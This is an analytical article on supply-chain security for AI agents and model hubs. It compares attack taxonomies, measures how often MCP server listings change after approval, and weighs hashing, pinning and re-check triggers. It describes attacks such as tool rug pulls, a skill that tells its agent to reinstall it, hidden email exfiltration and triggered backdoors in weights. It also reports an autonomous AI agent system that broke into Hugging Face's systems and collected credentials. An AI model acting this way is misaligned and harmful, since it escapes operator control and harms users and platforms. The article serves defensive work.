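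NIST AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Chang and colleagues note that NIST says its terms and definitions are not exhaustive. The lack of an exact label for a case is therefore only weak evidence that NIST considers the case unimportant.

*SoK*, an agentic supply-chain taxonomy (Yang, Yang and colleagues, February 2026), instead sorts attacks on tools by the step at which the agent encounters them. In discovery, the agent picks a tool, and an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent or write a description that matches common requests. In implementation, the agent loads the tool's code, which may hide a backdoor or install a malicious dependency. In invocation, the agent may run the tool with too much authority or with manipulated inputs.

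None of the discovery or implementation entries covers components that change after being approved, because the paper models agents that find tools while they work, without anyone vetting the tools first. That setup is realistic for an agent that picks its own skills from a public marketplace, but it leaves out companies that keep a list of approved components.

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) does account for time, assessing risks across the creation, operation and update of an MCP server. The update phase includes verifying access permissions after an update, but no phase covers withdrawing a server from use.

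### One changed skill and one reused model name

The Paperclip skills and Unit 42's reuse of abandoned model names are a good test of attack taxonomies because both began with a clean component but differed in what changed later. The Paperclip attacker changed the content under its own name, while Unit 42 took over names that their original owners had abandoned.

| Taxonomy | Paperclip skill that turned malicious | Model uploaded under an abandoned name |
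|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, July 2026 | AI Supply Chain Rug Pull, with AI Agent Tool for the way in | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (Models), with AI Supply Chain Compromise (Model) for the way in. No supply-chain entry for taking over the name |
| Shen and colleagues | MCP-16, if a skill counts as an MCP component | None, because the taxonomy covers only MCP |
| Chang and colleagues | Supply-chain threat | Supply-chain threat, as an attack on a model repository |
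| Yang and colleagues | Implementation, as a malicious extension | None, because the taxonomy covers data and tools |
| OWASP agentic list | ASI04, or several entries at once | ASI04, if an agent runs on the model |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Supply chain, which Cisco rates as partly covered | Supply chain, which Cisco rates as partly covered |

Only ATLAS and MCP-38 have a label that records the change in the skill. Yang and colleagues' label identifies the step at which the malicious content reached the agent, so a skill that was malicious from the start would get the same label.

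The labels for the reused name leave out more. ATLAS gives Unit 42's model the same two labels as the two pickle files that ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face. But catching those files required a better scanner, while catching the reused names required checking whether the publisher still existed. An operator who reads only the labels would see one problem and might buy only one control. Adding Establish Accounts (AML.T0021) for the registration of the old name would not help much, since that label also fits anyone who opens a new account for an attack.

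The closest ATLAS entry to name reuse is Container Registry (AML.T0010.004), in which an attacker overwrites an existing image name or tag so that users fetch the attacker's image instead. In both, an old reference leads to new content. However, MITRE limits the entry to container images and describes an attacker who has broken into the victim's registry, whereas Unit 42 registered available names without breaking into anything.

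Analysts can also disagree within ATLAS. MITRE advises that a package that only delivers ordinary malware, without subverting how the tool works, may be better described as a malicious package than as AI Agent Tool Poisoning. Many of the ClawHub skills seem to be of this kind, since their documentation told users to download malware. Yet MITRE cites OpenSourceMalware's report on those skills in its entry for publishing poisoned agent tools. One analyst could reasonably classify a ClawHub skill as a poisoned tool and another as a malicious package, so their counts would differ.

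### Two meanings of persistence

In security writing, persistence normally means that an attacker keeps access to a victim's system. MITRE's Persistence tactic covers methods of keeping that access through restarts, changed credentials and similar interruptions. Yang and colleagues use the word in a related sense, for poisoned entries in an agent's memory that influence the agent in later sessions. A bad component can also persist in a catalog, where it stays listed and new users keep finding it.

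A malicious component can keep doing harm after it is delisted, or stay listed without compromising anyone. Installed copies of postmark-mcp kept sending emails after the package was removed from npm, and MITRE notes in its Implementation entry that poisoned tools may persist after their listings are removed. The two malicious Hugging Face models stayed listed until ReversingLabs reported them, but they may not have compromised anyone.

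The two can also reinforce each other. Zenity described a skill that told the agent to reinstall it if anyone deleted it. If the agent fetches the new copy from the catalog, the attacker's continued access to the victim depends on the listing, and delisting the skill would prevent the reinstallation. Delisting would not stop the agent from reinstalling a copy stored on the attacker's own server.

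ATLAS has no entry for the second meaning among its supply-chain and tool-poisoning techniques, but it has entries for three acts that lead to it: publishing a poisoned component, the rug pull and Reputation Inflation. MITRE files none of the three under Persistence, so filtering ATLAS by that tactic returns AI Agent Tool Poisoning and the poisoning of an agent's stored context but not the rug pull. MCP-16 likewise covers a change in behavior, and the update phase in Anbiaee and colleagues' framework covers the server, not its listing.

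ATLAS also has no entry for uploading many near-identical skills, as attackers did on ClawHub. Doing so is aimed fairly directly at staying listed, though the attackers may also have wanted to appear in more searches. Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts covers each upload but not the effect of repeating it. MITRE could add an entry for repeated uploads without changing the purpose of ATLAS, because uploading is something the attacker does.

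### Operator failures in an attack taxonomy

ClawHub's operators left up skills that researchers had already reported to them. No ATLAS technique describes this, and there are good reasons not to add one. All 16 ATLAS tactics describe something an adversary is trying to do. An operator who is slow to delete a file isn't an adversary, and the delay gives security testers no attack to reproduce. Shen and colleagues include only threats that someone has successfully executed, which would also exclude the delay because it isn't an attack.

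An entry for slow removal would also make the statistics less useful. Delay can follow any attack, so the label would apply to a large share of incidents without identifying how the attacker got in. The number of days a component stayed exposed is more informative than a yes-or-no label. Duties such as removing reported components fit better in a risk-management framework, such as NIST's framework for AI, which Shen and colleagues describe as organized around the functions Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

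Operators who use an attack taxonomy as their only checklist can miss failures of their own. Slow removal was the failure most fully within ClawHub's control, and it would not have been on a list of attacks.

MITRE could fix most of this without listing operators among the attackers. It could link the rug pull to a mitigation for re-validating components and removing bad ones, and it could add dates to its case studies. PromptRiskDB's copy of the postmark-mcp case has only one date, 1 September 2025, which is two weeks before Snyk's date for the first version of the package. If each case study included the dates when the malicious version appeared, the package was taken down and the last known user removed it, readers could calculate exposure windows and use them to compare catalogs.

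## How much listed components change after admission

An admission check describes a component as it was on one day. In 2026, several researchers measured how soon that description goes out of date for MCP servers. Their figures range from under 9% to over half, mainly because they measured different things. Some compared the text of registry entries, while others checked the tools inside a package, the answers a tool gives, or whether a server still responds.

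### Registry entries over 89 days

A study published in August 2026 compared 120 snapshots of the official MCP Registry taken over the 88.6 days up to 28 July. The registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers in that time, and 19,099 different servers appeared in at least one snapshot. The study tracked changes to each server's description, a short text written by the publisher, and to its whole entry, which changes when the publisher announces a new version.

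Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, summarizes the result as 8.6% of servers ever rewriting their descriptions while the most active 5% generated 61% of change events. Both numbers are in the study, but they measure different kinds of change. The 8.6% is the share of servers whose description changed within the 89 days. The 61% counts changes to any part of an entry, including routine version updates, among servers that appeared across at least ten intervals between snapshots. It doesn't show that 5% of servers wrote 61% of the new descriptions. Overall, 24.8% of servers changed some part of their entry.

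The average is misleading because a few servers that change repeatedly push it up, while three quarters never changed. The study's simple projection corresponds to a chance of about 1.5% per server per day. If every server had that chance, the share changing within 30 days would be 1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30, or about 36%, and within 89 days it would be 73%. But the observed share after 30 days was only 11.9%. In any one period, 13.8% of the servers that had already rewritten a description did so again, while 2.8% of the rest rewrote one.

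Roughly half of the servers that changed during the study's test periods joined the registry after the period began, so an operator who watches only servers with a history of changes will miss these new ones. The study therefore recommends re-checking a description whenever its text changes, and the whole catalog at regular intervals.

The study's author also runs a commercial scanner that assessed each description once, when it first read the entry. In July the author compared 18,543 of the scanner's current verdicts with the registry and found that 747 (4%) applied to text the publisher no longer used. In 379 of those cases, the text was already out of date when the scanner assessed it, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry. In the other 368 (2% of all the verdicts compared), the publisher changed the text afterwards. Outsiders can't check these counts because the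 scanner's records are not public, but the counts suggest that reading old copies can cause as many outdated verdicts as later changes by publishers do.

The snapshots come from one registry and contain only what publishers wrote there, so the 8.6% rate applies to descriptions and is weak evidence about the software itself.

### Changes between published versions

The census in *Same Name, Different Server* goes back further, to September 2025. It compares each version of a server with the previous one and counts a change if the description, packages or remote addresses differ. Only 8,900 of the 21,643 servers had published more than one version, which gave 37,160 pairs to compare.

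Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed at least one of these. They make up 21% of all servers in the registry, which includes servers with a single version, where no change can be observed.

| What changed between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
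| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |
| Instructions for starting the package | 311 | 3.5% |

The census classes 40.6% of the multi-version servers as having drifted silently, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. The label sounds worse than it is, because every rewritten description counts, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake. About nine in ten of the servers in this group had rewritten a description. The group also includes servers whose publishers pointed users to a new machine.

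The 3,242 servers with a new description make up 15% of the whole registry, compared with 8.6% in the 89-day study. These figures are compatible because the census covers up to eleven months of a server's history, while the 89-day study covers about three.

The 370 servers that moved to a different host matter more for security. Each server keeps its name, but requests now go to another machine, and the protocol doesn't notify users who have already installed it. The census treats most of these moves as routine migrations and does not claim that they were malicious, but nothing in the registry distinguishes a migration from a takeover. The 4.2% figure doesn't depend on a few very active publishers. One server had published 1,159 versions, but counting at most 20 version changes per server shifted the figure by less than 0.05 percentage points.

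Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, and three quarters had changed within 6.5 days. The paper concludes that a user's review at install time typically describes a server that had already changed the same day. That conclusion is too strong, because the paper measures time from the server's first listing, not from installation. If a developer fixes a broken entry an hour after publishing it, the change counts as zero days, but a user who arrives two months later reviews the fixed entry. The figure matters much more to a catalog operator who checks servers on the day they are listed.

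Neither study could observe tool definitions, because the registry's records contain none. When the developer of parcel-tracker reworded a tool description in version 1.1.0, a reviewer comparing registry entries would have seen only a new version number. To find the new wording, the reviewer would have to obtain both versions of the package and compare their tools. For a remote server, the old version is gone, so the reviewer needs a copy of the tool list saved at admission. The census extracted 69,027 tool declarations from source code on GitHub, but only at one point in time, so it can't show how often they change.

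### Tools that change inside a package

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the tools in the earliest and latest versions of 515 servers published on npm, which had 9,273 versions between them. Publishers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. On average, servers also gained tools and parameters over time, and their descriptions got longer.

54.6% of the original tools had changed or disappeared, far more than an operator might expect from the registry studies. This isn't a monthly or yearly rate, because the servers' histories differ in length. The tools of an ordinary listed server probably change less, because the sampled servers averaged 18 versions each, against 3.4 in the census, and Liu and colleagues kept only servers they could deploy.

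Changes like these can cause problems even without an attacker. Liu and colleagues had a language model make realistic edits to the tools of 123 servers, then gave agents the same tasks on the old and new versions. GPT-5.4's task-completion score fell by 13.7% on the edited servers. Operators may therefore want to know about such changes for the sake of reliability alone.

### Pinned servers that answer differently

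Pinning a server to one version should stop this kind of change. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also keeps a tool's answers the same. The study chose 18 servers that had reputable publishers and many downloads and appeared to run without access keys, and pinned each to an exact version. Two turned out to need keys, leaving 16 servers with 59 tools. The study called only tools that read data, so that the test could not alter anything.

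On the first day, the researchers sent each tool a set of inputs three times to measure how much its answers normally vary. They sent the inputs again on eleven occasions over 77 days. After removing details such as timestamps from the answers, they counted a tool as changed only if its answers differed from the original ones by more than this normal variation.

Seven of the 59 tools changed, on four of the 16 servers, although the recorded version of every server stayed the same throughout.

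| Tools that changed | When | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three tools on a weather server | Within a day | New weather data |
| A tool that recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation | Slightly within a day, completely by day 55 | Apparently a change in the online service it queries |
| Two file tools and one tool on a reference server | By day 22, after a reinstallation | A different release of a library that the servers depend on |

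The weather tools worked as intended, since a tool that reports live data has to give different answers from day to day. A monitor that treated every difference as suspicious would flag such a tool constantly. The documentation tool is harder to judge. Its answers drifted steadily away from the originals while two other tools on the same server did not change at all, and the researchers could not identify the exact cause.

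The last group shows a gap in pinning itself. During the test, the researchers had to reinstall four servers and used the same version numbers as before. But the servers' software kit accepts any release of a certain validation library across two major versions, and the reinstallation brought in a different one. The only visible effect was new wording in error messages. A malicious release could have arrived the same way, and the version number on the company's list would still have been correct.

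Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of the seven changes. They excluded three other apparent changes that their own equipment had caused, including one that began when somebody renamed a folder on the test machine. Seven of 59 is about 12%, but the sample was small and its servers were chosen partly for their good reputation, so the rate may not hold for the whole registry. Ten of the 35 tools with steady answers on the first day had also answered every input with an error, so their steadiness means little.

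The test also can't detect harmful changes that don't affect the answers. The malicious version of postmark-mcp could have returned its usual confirmation and been counted as unchanged.

### Servers that stop answering

Padilla (2026) reports in *Exposed by Design* that 41.6% of confirmed internet-facing MCP servers disappeared within three days. On four days in July 2026, Padilla gathered possible server addresses from eleven sources, such as package registries, MCP directories and internet-wide scans, and sent each address the protocol's opening message. A server counted as confirmed if it gave a valid reply.

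| Date | Addresses tried | Servers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Not recorded | 72 |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 |

Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) gave no valid reply on 24 July. In one chart, Padilla labels the fall from 464 to 296 servers as 41.6%, but the net fall is smaller, at 36%, because 25 servers that did not answer on 21 July answered on 24 July.

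A server that fails to answer once has not necessarily closed. Under Padilla's method, a server also dropped out if the connection timed out or if it had started to require a login, and there was no fifth run to show how many of the 193 came back. The earlier runs are also a reason for caution, because each seems likely to have reached a different part of a population of servers that come and go. Between 18 and 21 July, the number of addresses tried rose by 13% while the number of confirmed servers more than tripled. Padilla counts 640 different servers over the four runs, which implies that 151 servers confirmed in the first two runs did not answer in either of the last two. The first two runs confirmed at most 212 different servers, so at least 71% of them were missing later. Servers may instead have been disappearing even faster in mid-July, but that seems less likely.

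Padilla takes the disappearances as a sign that developers deploy servers without security review. The scans did not record whether anyone had reviewed a server, so the data can't establish this. Short-lived test deployments on free or cheap hosting would produce the same pattern.

The 41.6% also can't be a steady rate for remote servers in general. A group that lost that share every three days would have less than 1% of its members left after a month. Liu and colleagues found a much slower decline when they tested 1,869 remote servers listed on Smithery, a hosting platform and directory for MCP servers, every week for three months. 72.7% worked in the first week and 52.0% in the twelfth. Their introduction gives the share of unavailable servers as 20.7%, but that is the percentage-point drop between those weeks, and 48% were unavailable by the end.

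Results depend heavily on what counts as available. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, reached only 56 of 150 Smithery servers (37%) and 20 of 29 in the official registry. Because this was a single measurement, it gives no rate of change. Of the 76 reachable servers, 63 required a login before showing their tools, so an outside reviewer could not have read those tool lists or noticed changes in them.

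Servers that users install on their own machines fail as well. In August 2026, Afsar drew 400 at random from 7,258 npm servers in the official registry and tried to start each one once, without access keys. Of these, 195 (48.8%) started and answered correctly, 150 (37.5%) did not, 53 needed keys, and two had packages that were no longer available. Afsar did not retry any server, so some of the failures may have been temporary. Among 24 well-known servers picked by hand, 16 passed the same test, so studies that choose servers by reputation probably overestimate the share of the registry that works.

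Afsar treats the 37.5% as evidence of churn and Padilla's result as supporting it. A server that failed in August may have broken after it was listed, or it may never have worked. Only a second test of the same 400 servers could distinguish these two cases.

Registry entries, in contrast, rarely disappear. The 89-day study recorded 19,099 servers in total and 18,966 in its last snapshot, so about 133 had left the list. Entries for dead servers therefore accumulate, and operators can't re-check a server that no longer runs.

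### Why the rates differ

A component's parts change for different reasons, and a reviewer has to look for each change in a different place.

| What drifts | What makes it change | Where a reviewer can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The publisher rewrites it and publishes a new version | The registry entry |
| Version number | The publisher releases anything at all | The registry entry, if the publisher updates it |
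| Code the user installs | A new release of the package or of something it depends on | The installed files, including dependencies |
| Code on a remote server | The server's operator replaces it at any time | Only the tool list and the answers |
| Behavior | Any change of code, or new data from a service the tool uses | The tool's answers |
| Availability | The operator stops running the server, breaks it or adds a login | An attempt to connect |

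Publishers seldom have a reason to rewrite a description that still fits. They release new versions whenever they fix something, and some probably release automatically, which would explain a server with 1,159 versions. A tool's behavior can change even when its publisher does nothing, as the weather tools' behavior did within a day. A remote server also stops responding if nobody maintains it.

Remote servers are the hardest to track and are becoming more common. Between 14 July and 22 August 2026, the share of registry entries that offered only a remote address rose from 42.6% to 49.7%, according to Afsar.

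In Shen and colleagues' taxonomy, the entry for rug pulls lists several ways to carry one out:

- replacing a tool's description after an audit
- moving the server's address to an attacker's machine
- adding a backdoor to the code
- switching to a malicious version of a dependency
- making many small changes that look harmless one at a time

Comparing registry entries would reveal only the change of address, and only if the attacker declared it in a new version.

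### Why a drift rate is not a rate of malice

These studies counted rewritten text, new packages, different answers and missing servers, not attacks, and most such changes have ordinary explanations. In the census, a search of 14,353 servers' files for hidden instructions in tool descriptions found none. The search used fixed patterns, so it could have missed disguised instructions, but undisguised ones must be rare in the registry.

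In the census, servers that had drifted silently had nearly three times the odds of a serious security finding. Those findings are mostly weaknesses such as missing authentication, though, not signs of a hostile publisher, and hand-checking confirmed only 56% of a sample of the scanner's findings. The census suggests that careless maintenance explains both the drift and the weaknesses. That is plausible, and if it is right, drift is more useful for identifying poorly maintained servers than malicious ones.

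The 89-day study also compared servers before and after a public scanner flagged them. Flagged servers changed at 0.93 times the normal rate, which gives no sign that publishers rushed to alter their entries. This is weak evidence about how a dishonest publisher would react, because few servers had flags and their publishers may not have known about them.

Malicious changes can be too small to register as drift, like the single line added to postmark-mcp, or can lie outside the component, like the web page behind AIR's fake skill. A catalog's drift rate, whether it is low or as high as half the servers every month, therefore doesn't show whether the catalog contains an attacker. Operators can use it to estimate how many admission checks no longer match the components on offer.

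### Models and skills

For model hubs, nobody seems to have published comparable figures on how often publishers replace a listed model's files, or how often a publisher's name passes to someone else. Unit 42's takeovers of abandoned names don't show how often such transfers happen. Hugging Face scans files at each commit, so it should have the dated records needed to calculate a rate.

The MCP figures are a poor substitute for figures on models. Downloaded weights don't query outside services, such as a weather service, so a model pinned to exact files should behave more consistently than a pinned server.

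No drift rate is available for skills either. Koi's count of malicious skills on ClawHub doesn't show how many were once clean. The Paperclip skills are a dated example of skills changing after they were listed, but one example is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

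## Choosing what triggers a new check

A company with 1,000 approved components can't review all of them every day, so the catalog's operator needs rules for when to re-check them. Re-checking a component only when its publisher uploads something new isn't enough, because AIR's fake skill and the models under reused names became dangerous while their listings stayed the same.

Researchers have proposed other triggers. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that AI applications ask for fresh approval whenever a tool's definition changes. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026), the 89-day registry study from the previous section, recommends re-checking a listing when its text changes and checking the whole catalog regularly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) argues that people should judge a model together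 with the agent system around it, so a change in that system is also a reason to re-check the model.

| Group | Trigger | Who proposes or uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the component | New version | Errico and colleagues, for company registries |
| Change in the component | New files in a model | Hugging Face, which scans at each commit |
| Change in the component | Different tool definition or permissions | Bhatt and colleagues |
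| Change in the component | Different description in the listing | Bharti |
| Change in the component | Different content behind an outside link | No established user; AIR's fake skill shows the need |
| Change around it | Publisher's account disappears | Google, which looks for such models every day |
| Change around it | Different release of a dependency | Shen and colleagues list it as a form of rug pull |
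| Change around it | Security advisory | Public vulnerability databases supply the notices |
| Change around it | The agent using the component gains new powers | Follows from Matsuoka's argument |
| New knowledge | Report from a user or researcher | Hugging Face, which removed two models after one |
| New knowledge | Better scanner | Hugging Face improved its scanner in 2025, but its documents describe scans only at each commit |
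| New knowledge | Flaw in the admission check | The person who reported such a flaw in the MCP Registry in 2026 |
| Elapsed time | Regular sweep of the catalog | Bharti |
| Elapsed time | Expiry date on each approval | Bharti's own scanner |

### Hashing a tool definition

When an AI application connects to an MCP server, it requests the definitions of the server's tools. The server's owner can reword a definition after a user has approved the tool, and the agent will then read the new wording. Shen and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that current applications do not alert users to such a change. *MCP rug-pull attack worries mount* (Mello, 2026) reports the same weakness, citing the researcher Nasser Ali Alzahrani, who points out that the protocol has no content hash and that applications keep no copy of what the user approved.

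A hash is a short value computed from some content. Changing even one character of the content changes the hash, so an application can store the hash of an approved tool definition and later compare it with the hash of the current one. Bhatt and colleagues based their June 2025 proposal, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), on this idea.

1. The publisher writes a definition with the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions, and signs it with a private key.
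2. The application checks the signature with the publisher's public key and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
3. The application looks for an earlier approval of the same tool. If it finds none, it asks the user to approve the tool.
4. If the user approved the same version before, the application compares the definition's hash with the stored one. If they differ, someone changed the definition without changing the version number, and the application asks for approval again.
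5. If the version number is higher than the approved one, the application asks the user to approve the new version. If it is lower, the application logs a warning, and a policy determines whether to allow the tool.
6. After approval, the application stores the version, the hash and the permissions for the next comparison.

In a rug pull, a publisher makes a component malicious after it has been approved. A signature doesn't prevent this because the publisher can sign the malicious version too, so only a comparison with the approved version triggers a new check.

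A company can use the same procedure in its catalog, with its reviewers giving approval instead of each user. That would be an improvement, since a user asked to approve a new version in the middle of a task has little basis for refusing. The operator would compare new definitions with the tool list saved at admission. A company could also be stricter than ETDI at step 4 by blocking any definition that changed under an old version number until someone has looked into it. ETDI requires a new version number for every change to a definition, so a change without one is suspicious.

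The operator must also compute the hash the same way every time. When Bharti first compared a scanner's stored hashes with the registry, 781 records seemed out of date. For 34 of them, the hashes differed only because the scanner had removed extra spaces before hashing and Bharti's check had not.

### What a matching hash leaves unproved

If the hashes match, the definition is the one the reviewers approved, but the tool may still behave differently. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a tool that sets a new desktop wallpaper. Weeks after a user approves it, the provider changes the code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them, but leaves the version number at 1.0. ETDI would ask for approval again only if the definition changed too, and a dishonest provider has no reason to declare the new behavior.

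To narrow this gap, Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests its backend accepts and the replies it gives. A provider who changed the contract would then have to publish a new version. This would make honest providers' changes visible, but code can send data to an attacker while accepting the same requests and giving the same replies. For example, the line added to postmark-mcp sent a hidden copy of each email, and adding it needn't have changed the email tool's definition.

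A hash of the whole package would have exposed that change because the files were different, but it wouldn't catch every attack. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy of where to place defenses against attacks on MCP, describes a tool that passes review and turns malicious only at a certain time or in certain circumstances. The malicious code was already in the package the reviewers approved, so the hash never changes.

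For a remote server, the operator can hash only the definitions the server sends it, and a dishonest owner could send reviewers one version and users another. The user's application is better placed to catch this because it receives the definitions the agent will read. In Mello's article, Dan Graves of the security company WitnessAI recommends treating definitions as untrusted input every time an agent calls a tool. His company sells AI security products, but the reasoning is sound for remote servers because their owners can change a definition between calls.

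### Pinning a model to an exact revision

Pinning a model works much like pinning a package. Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository and identifies every commit by a hash that depends on the files and their history. The reviewer examines the model at one commit and records the publisher's name, the model's name and that hash. Programs in the company then request that exact commit. A program that doesn't specify a commit normally gets the latest files on the repository's main branch, which the publisher may have changed since the review.

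If a company pins a component to a specific commit, its programs keep fetching the same files after the publisher adds a new commit, and reviewers can examine the new files before anyone uses them. The pin also helps if someone else takes over an abandoned publisher name. The new owner's repository won't contain the old commit, so the download should fail rather than deliver the new owner's files. Pinning to a tag or branch name protects much less because publishers can move both. Some models also load code from a second repository, which needs its own pin.

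A pinned revision can still contain an attack that the reviewers missed. Pinning the two malicious pickle files that ReversingLabs found would have given users the same malware every time.

A model's weights can also contain a backdoor, which is behavior that appears only under a certain condition, such as a rare phrase, a date, a combination of topics or the presence of a particular tool. Matsuoka writes that either the original developer or someone who later fine-tunes, merges or compresses the model can train one in. Testers can't try every possible condition, so a model with a backdoor may behave well throughout the admission check.

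Matsuoka writes the behavior of an agent as a probability, *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*), where *a* is the agent's next output or action and θ is the model's weights. The behavior also depends on the current input (*x*), the environment, such as tool descriptions and retrieved documents (*e*), stored memory and configuration (*m*), and the software and permissions around the model (*h*). Pinning a revision fixes θ, but the tools, memory and permissions can still change. Testing a model in a chat window also gives reviewers little evidence of what the same weights will do in an agent with access to email.

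The evidence for these hidden behaviors comes mostly from models that researchers altered on purpose. Matsuoka looked for a public case in which an attacker both planted dormant instructions and later triggered destructive actions by many agents, and found none up to 5 August 2026. For most catalogs, an unsafe file or a changed publisher is probably a more urgent reason for a new check than a suspected backdoor in the weights.

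### Changes around the component

An operator who watches only hashes will miss changes in a component's surroundings. To notice a changed library like the one in Chen and colleagues' test, the operator has to record the version of every dependency at admission and compare the full list as well as the component's own version.

A change of owner is harder to see, because a publisher can sell a project and leave the account in place, as the developer of The Great Suspender did. A listing that disappears and returns is another possible sign. Bharti recorded 778 such returns in the MCP Registry in 89 days. The entry came back identical in 735 cases, which suggests brief technical faults, and with different content in the other 43.

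The registry ties each name to a GitHub account or a domain, so a stranger couldn't just claim a missing name, and Bharti's data don't show whether any name changed owners. Still, checking those 43 entries would take little work, about one entry every two days for a registry of nearly 19,000 servers. An operator who reviewed all 778 would spend most of the time on faults in the registry.

Using security advisories as a trigger takes less guesswork. The OSV's *MCP Registry* (2026) record, in an open vulnerability database, lists each affected version of a program in machine-readable form. An operator who records the exact version of every component and its dependencies can automatically check them all against new advisories, while one who records only names must first find out which versions people are using.

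Matsuoka's formula suggests that a change in how a component is used should also trigger a new check. If a company approves a model for summarizing documents and later connects it to tools that can delete files, a hidden flaw in the model could do much more damage, even though the model hasn't changed. The same is true of a skill that moves from an agent with no credentials to one that can send payments. Reviewers therefore need to record the use they approved so they can tell when it changes.

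### A flaw in the admission check

In May 2026 the MCP Registry's maintainers disclosed a flaw (CVE-2026-45781) in their ownership check for container images. For this check, the registry's software fetches an image's details and looks for the server's name.

The software fetched these details anonymously, and Docker Hub, a large host of container images, allows anonymous callers only 100 such requests every six hours from one internet address. After the registry reached this limit, Docker Hub refused further requests. The registry's software then logged a message, skipped the ownership check and accepted the entry. According to a comment in the code, this was intentional, to avoid delaying publishers during busy periods. For npm, PyPI and other package types, the software rejected an entry if it couldn't complete the check.

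According to GitHub's advisory *MCP Registry* (2026), an attacker could also use up the allowance on purpose and then list someone else's image under the attacker's own name. Users who installed it would have received the genuine image, so the maintainers rated the flaw low severity, at 3.5 out of 10. The person who reported it had suggested medium because the false entry could make an impostor look like a reputable publisher. The low rating seems fair for one false entry, but the reporter also noted that the check failed during ordinary busy periods, so the registry may have accepted many honest entries unchecked.

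Version 1.7.9 of the registry's software fixed the flaw. The ownership check runs when a publisher submits a version, so the fix protects new submissions but not entries already in the registry. Waiting for publishers to update them would take a long time, because three quarters of the server entries that Bharti followed didn't change in 89 days.

A re-check would have been fairly easy. The software logged each image whose ownership check it skipped, so if the maintainers kept their logs, they had a list to work from. Without the logs, they could have rerun the check on every container entry. Docker Hub allows logged-in callers 200 requests every six hours, so even 4,000 images would have taken about five days.

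The reporter had suggested that, if the maintainers kept accepting entries during rate limits, they should queue those entries for re-validation. Neither GitHub's advisory nor OSV's record mentions a re-check of older entries, though the maintainers may have done one without announcing it. There is also no public evidence that anyone used the flaw. The reporter demonstrated it on a private copy of the software and never tried it on the live registry.

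Companies that run their own catalog on the registry's software have the same problem on a smaller scale. OSV lists 33 affected versions, up to 1.7.8. A company that accepted container entries while running any of them should install the fixed version, then rerun the ownership check on its existing entries.

### Hugging Face after the July 2026 break-in

A break-in at the catalog itself may also call for a new check, because an intruder may have changed files that had already passed one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system, which investigators later traced to OpenAI, entered part of the company's production systems in July. It got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine used to process uploads, then collected credentials and reached several internal clusters over a weekend.

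On 16 July, Hugging Face said its software supply chain, meaning its own container images and published packages, was "verified clean". For public models, datasets and Spaces (hosted applications), it said it had found "no evidence of tampering". The second statement is weaker because a company could make it after checking only its logs, without comparing any files with earlier copies.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach (2026) reports that Hugging Face found no unauthorized commit, container image or package in its software supply chain, but cautions that this doesn't prove the intruder had no write access. Hugging Face's disclosure lists steps such as closing the two routes the dataset had used, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. It doesn't mention re-verifying the hosted models, so there is no public basis for saying that the company did so.

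Re-verifying a catalog after a break-in would mean comparing every stored file with a hash recorded before the break-in, ideally one kept on a system the intruder couldn't reach. Companies that use the catalog can do part of this themselves if they saved file hashes when they approved a model, by downloading the files again and comparing them. A record of the model's name alone isn't enough for this check.

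### Why past changes are a poor guide

An operator with little time might re-check the components that have changed most often. Bharti tested this on the MCP Registry's records by ranking servers according to their changes in the first 44 days, choosing the top 5%, and counting how many of the servers that changed later were in that group. Bharti then repeated the test with a 60-day period.

The top 5% of the ranking included 26–29% of the servers already listed when the ranking was made that later changed any part of their entries, five to six times as many as a random sample of the same size would have. It included only 19–22% of those that changed their descriptions, the text that Bharti's scanner judges. Counting servers that joined the registry after the ranking, it included about 9–12% of all servers with rewritten descriptions.

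Too few servers have a history of changes for the ranking to guide a larger budget. After 44 days, only 613 of 12,193 servers had ever rewritten their descriptions. A 5% budget allows 609 checks, enough to cover nearly all of them, so an operator who doubled the budget would choose the additional servers almost arbitrarily. The ranking also leaves out new servers, which account for about half of those that change.

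Bharti studied ordinary changes, but the argument is stronger for attacks. An attacker who wants a component to seem trustworthy has good reason to leave it unchanged until the malicious update, so ranking by past changes would put it near the bottom of the list.

Bharti instead proposes binding each approval to a hash of the text the reviewer judged. When the hash changes, the approval no longer applies and a new check is due. A regular sweep of the whole catalog covers whatever this misses. Bharti counted 38.7 description changes a day across the registry's roughly 19,000 servers in the last 30 days of the study. A monthly sweep would take about 630 checks a day, and a weekly one about 2,700.

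Binding approvals to content seems clearly better than ranking because it covers every component with little effort. But Bharti's numbers apply only to the registry description, which is limited to 100 characters. An operator can extend the same rule to package files, tool definitions and dependency lists, where most attacks described so far would have shown up, rather than in the description.

### When an approval should expire

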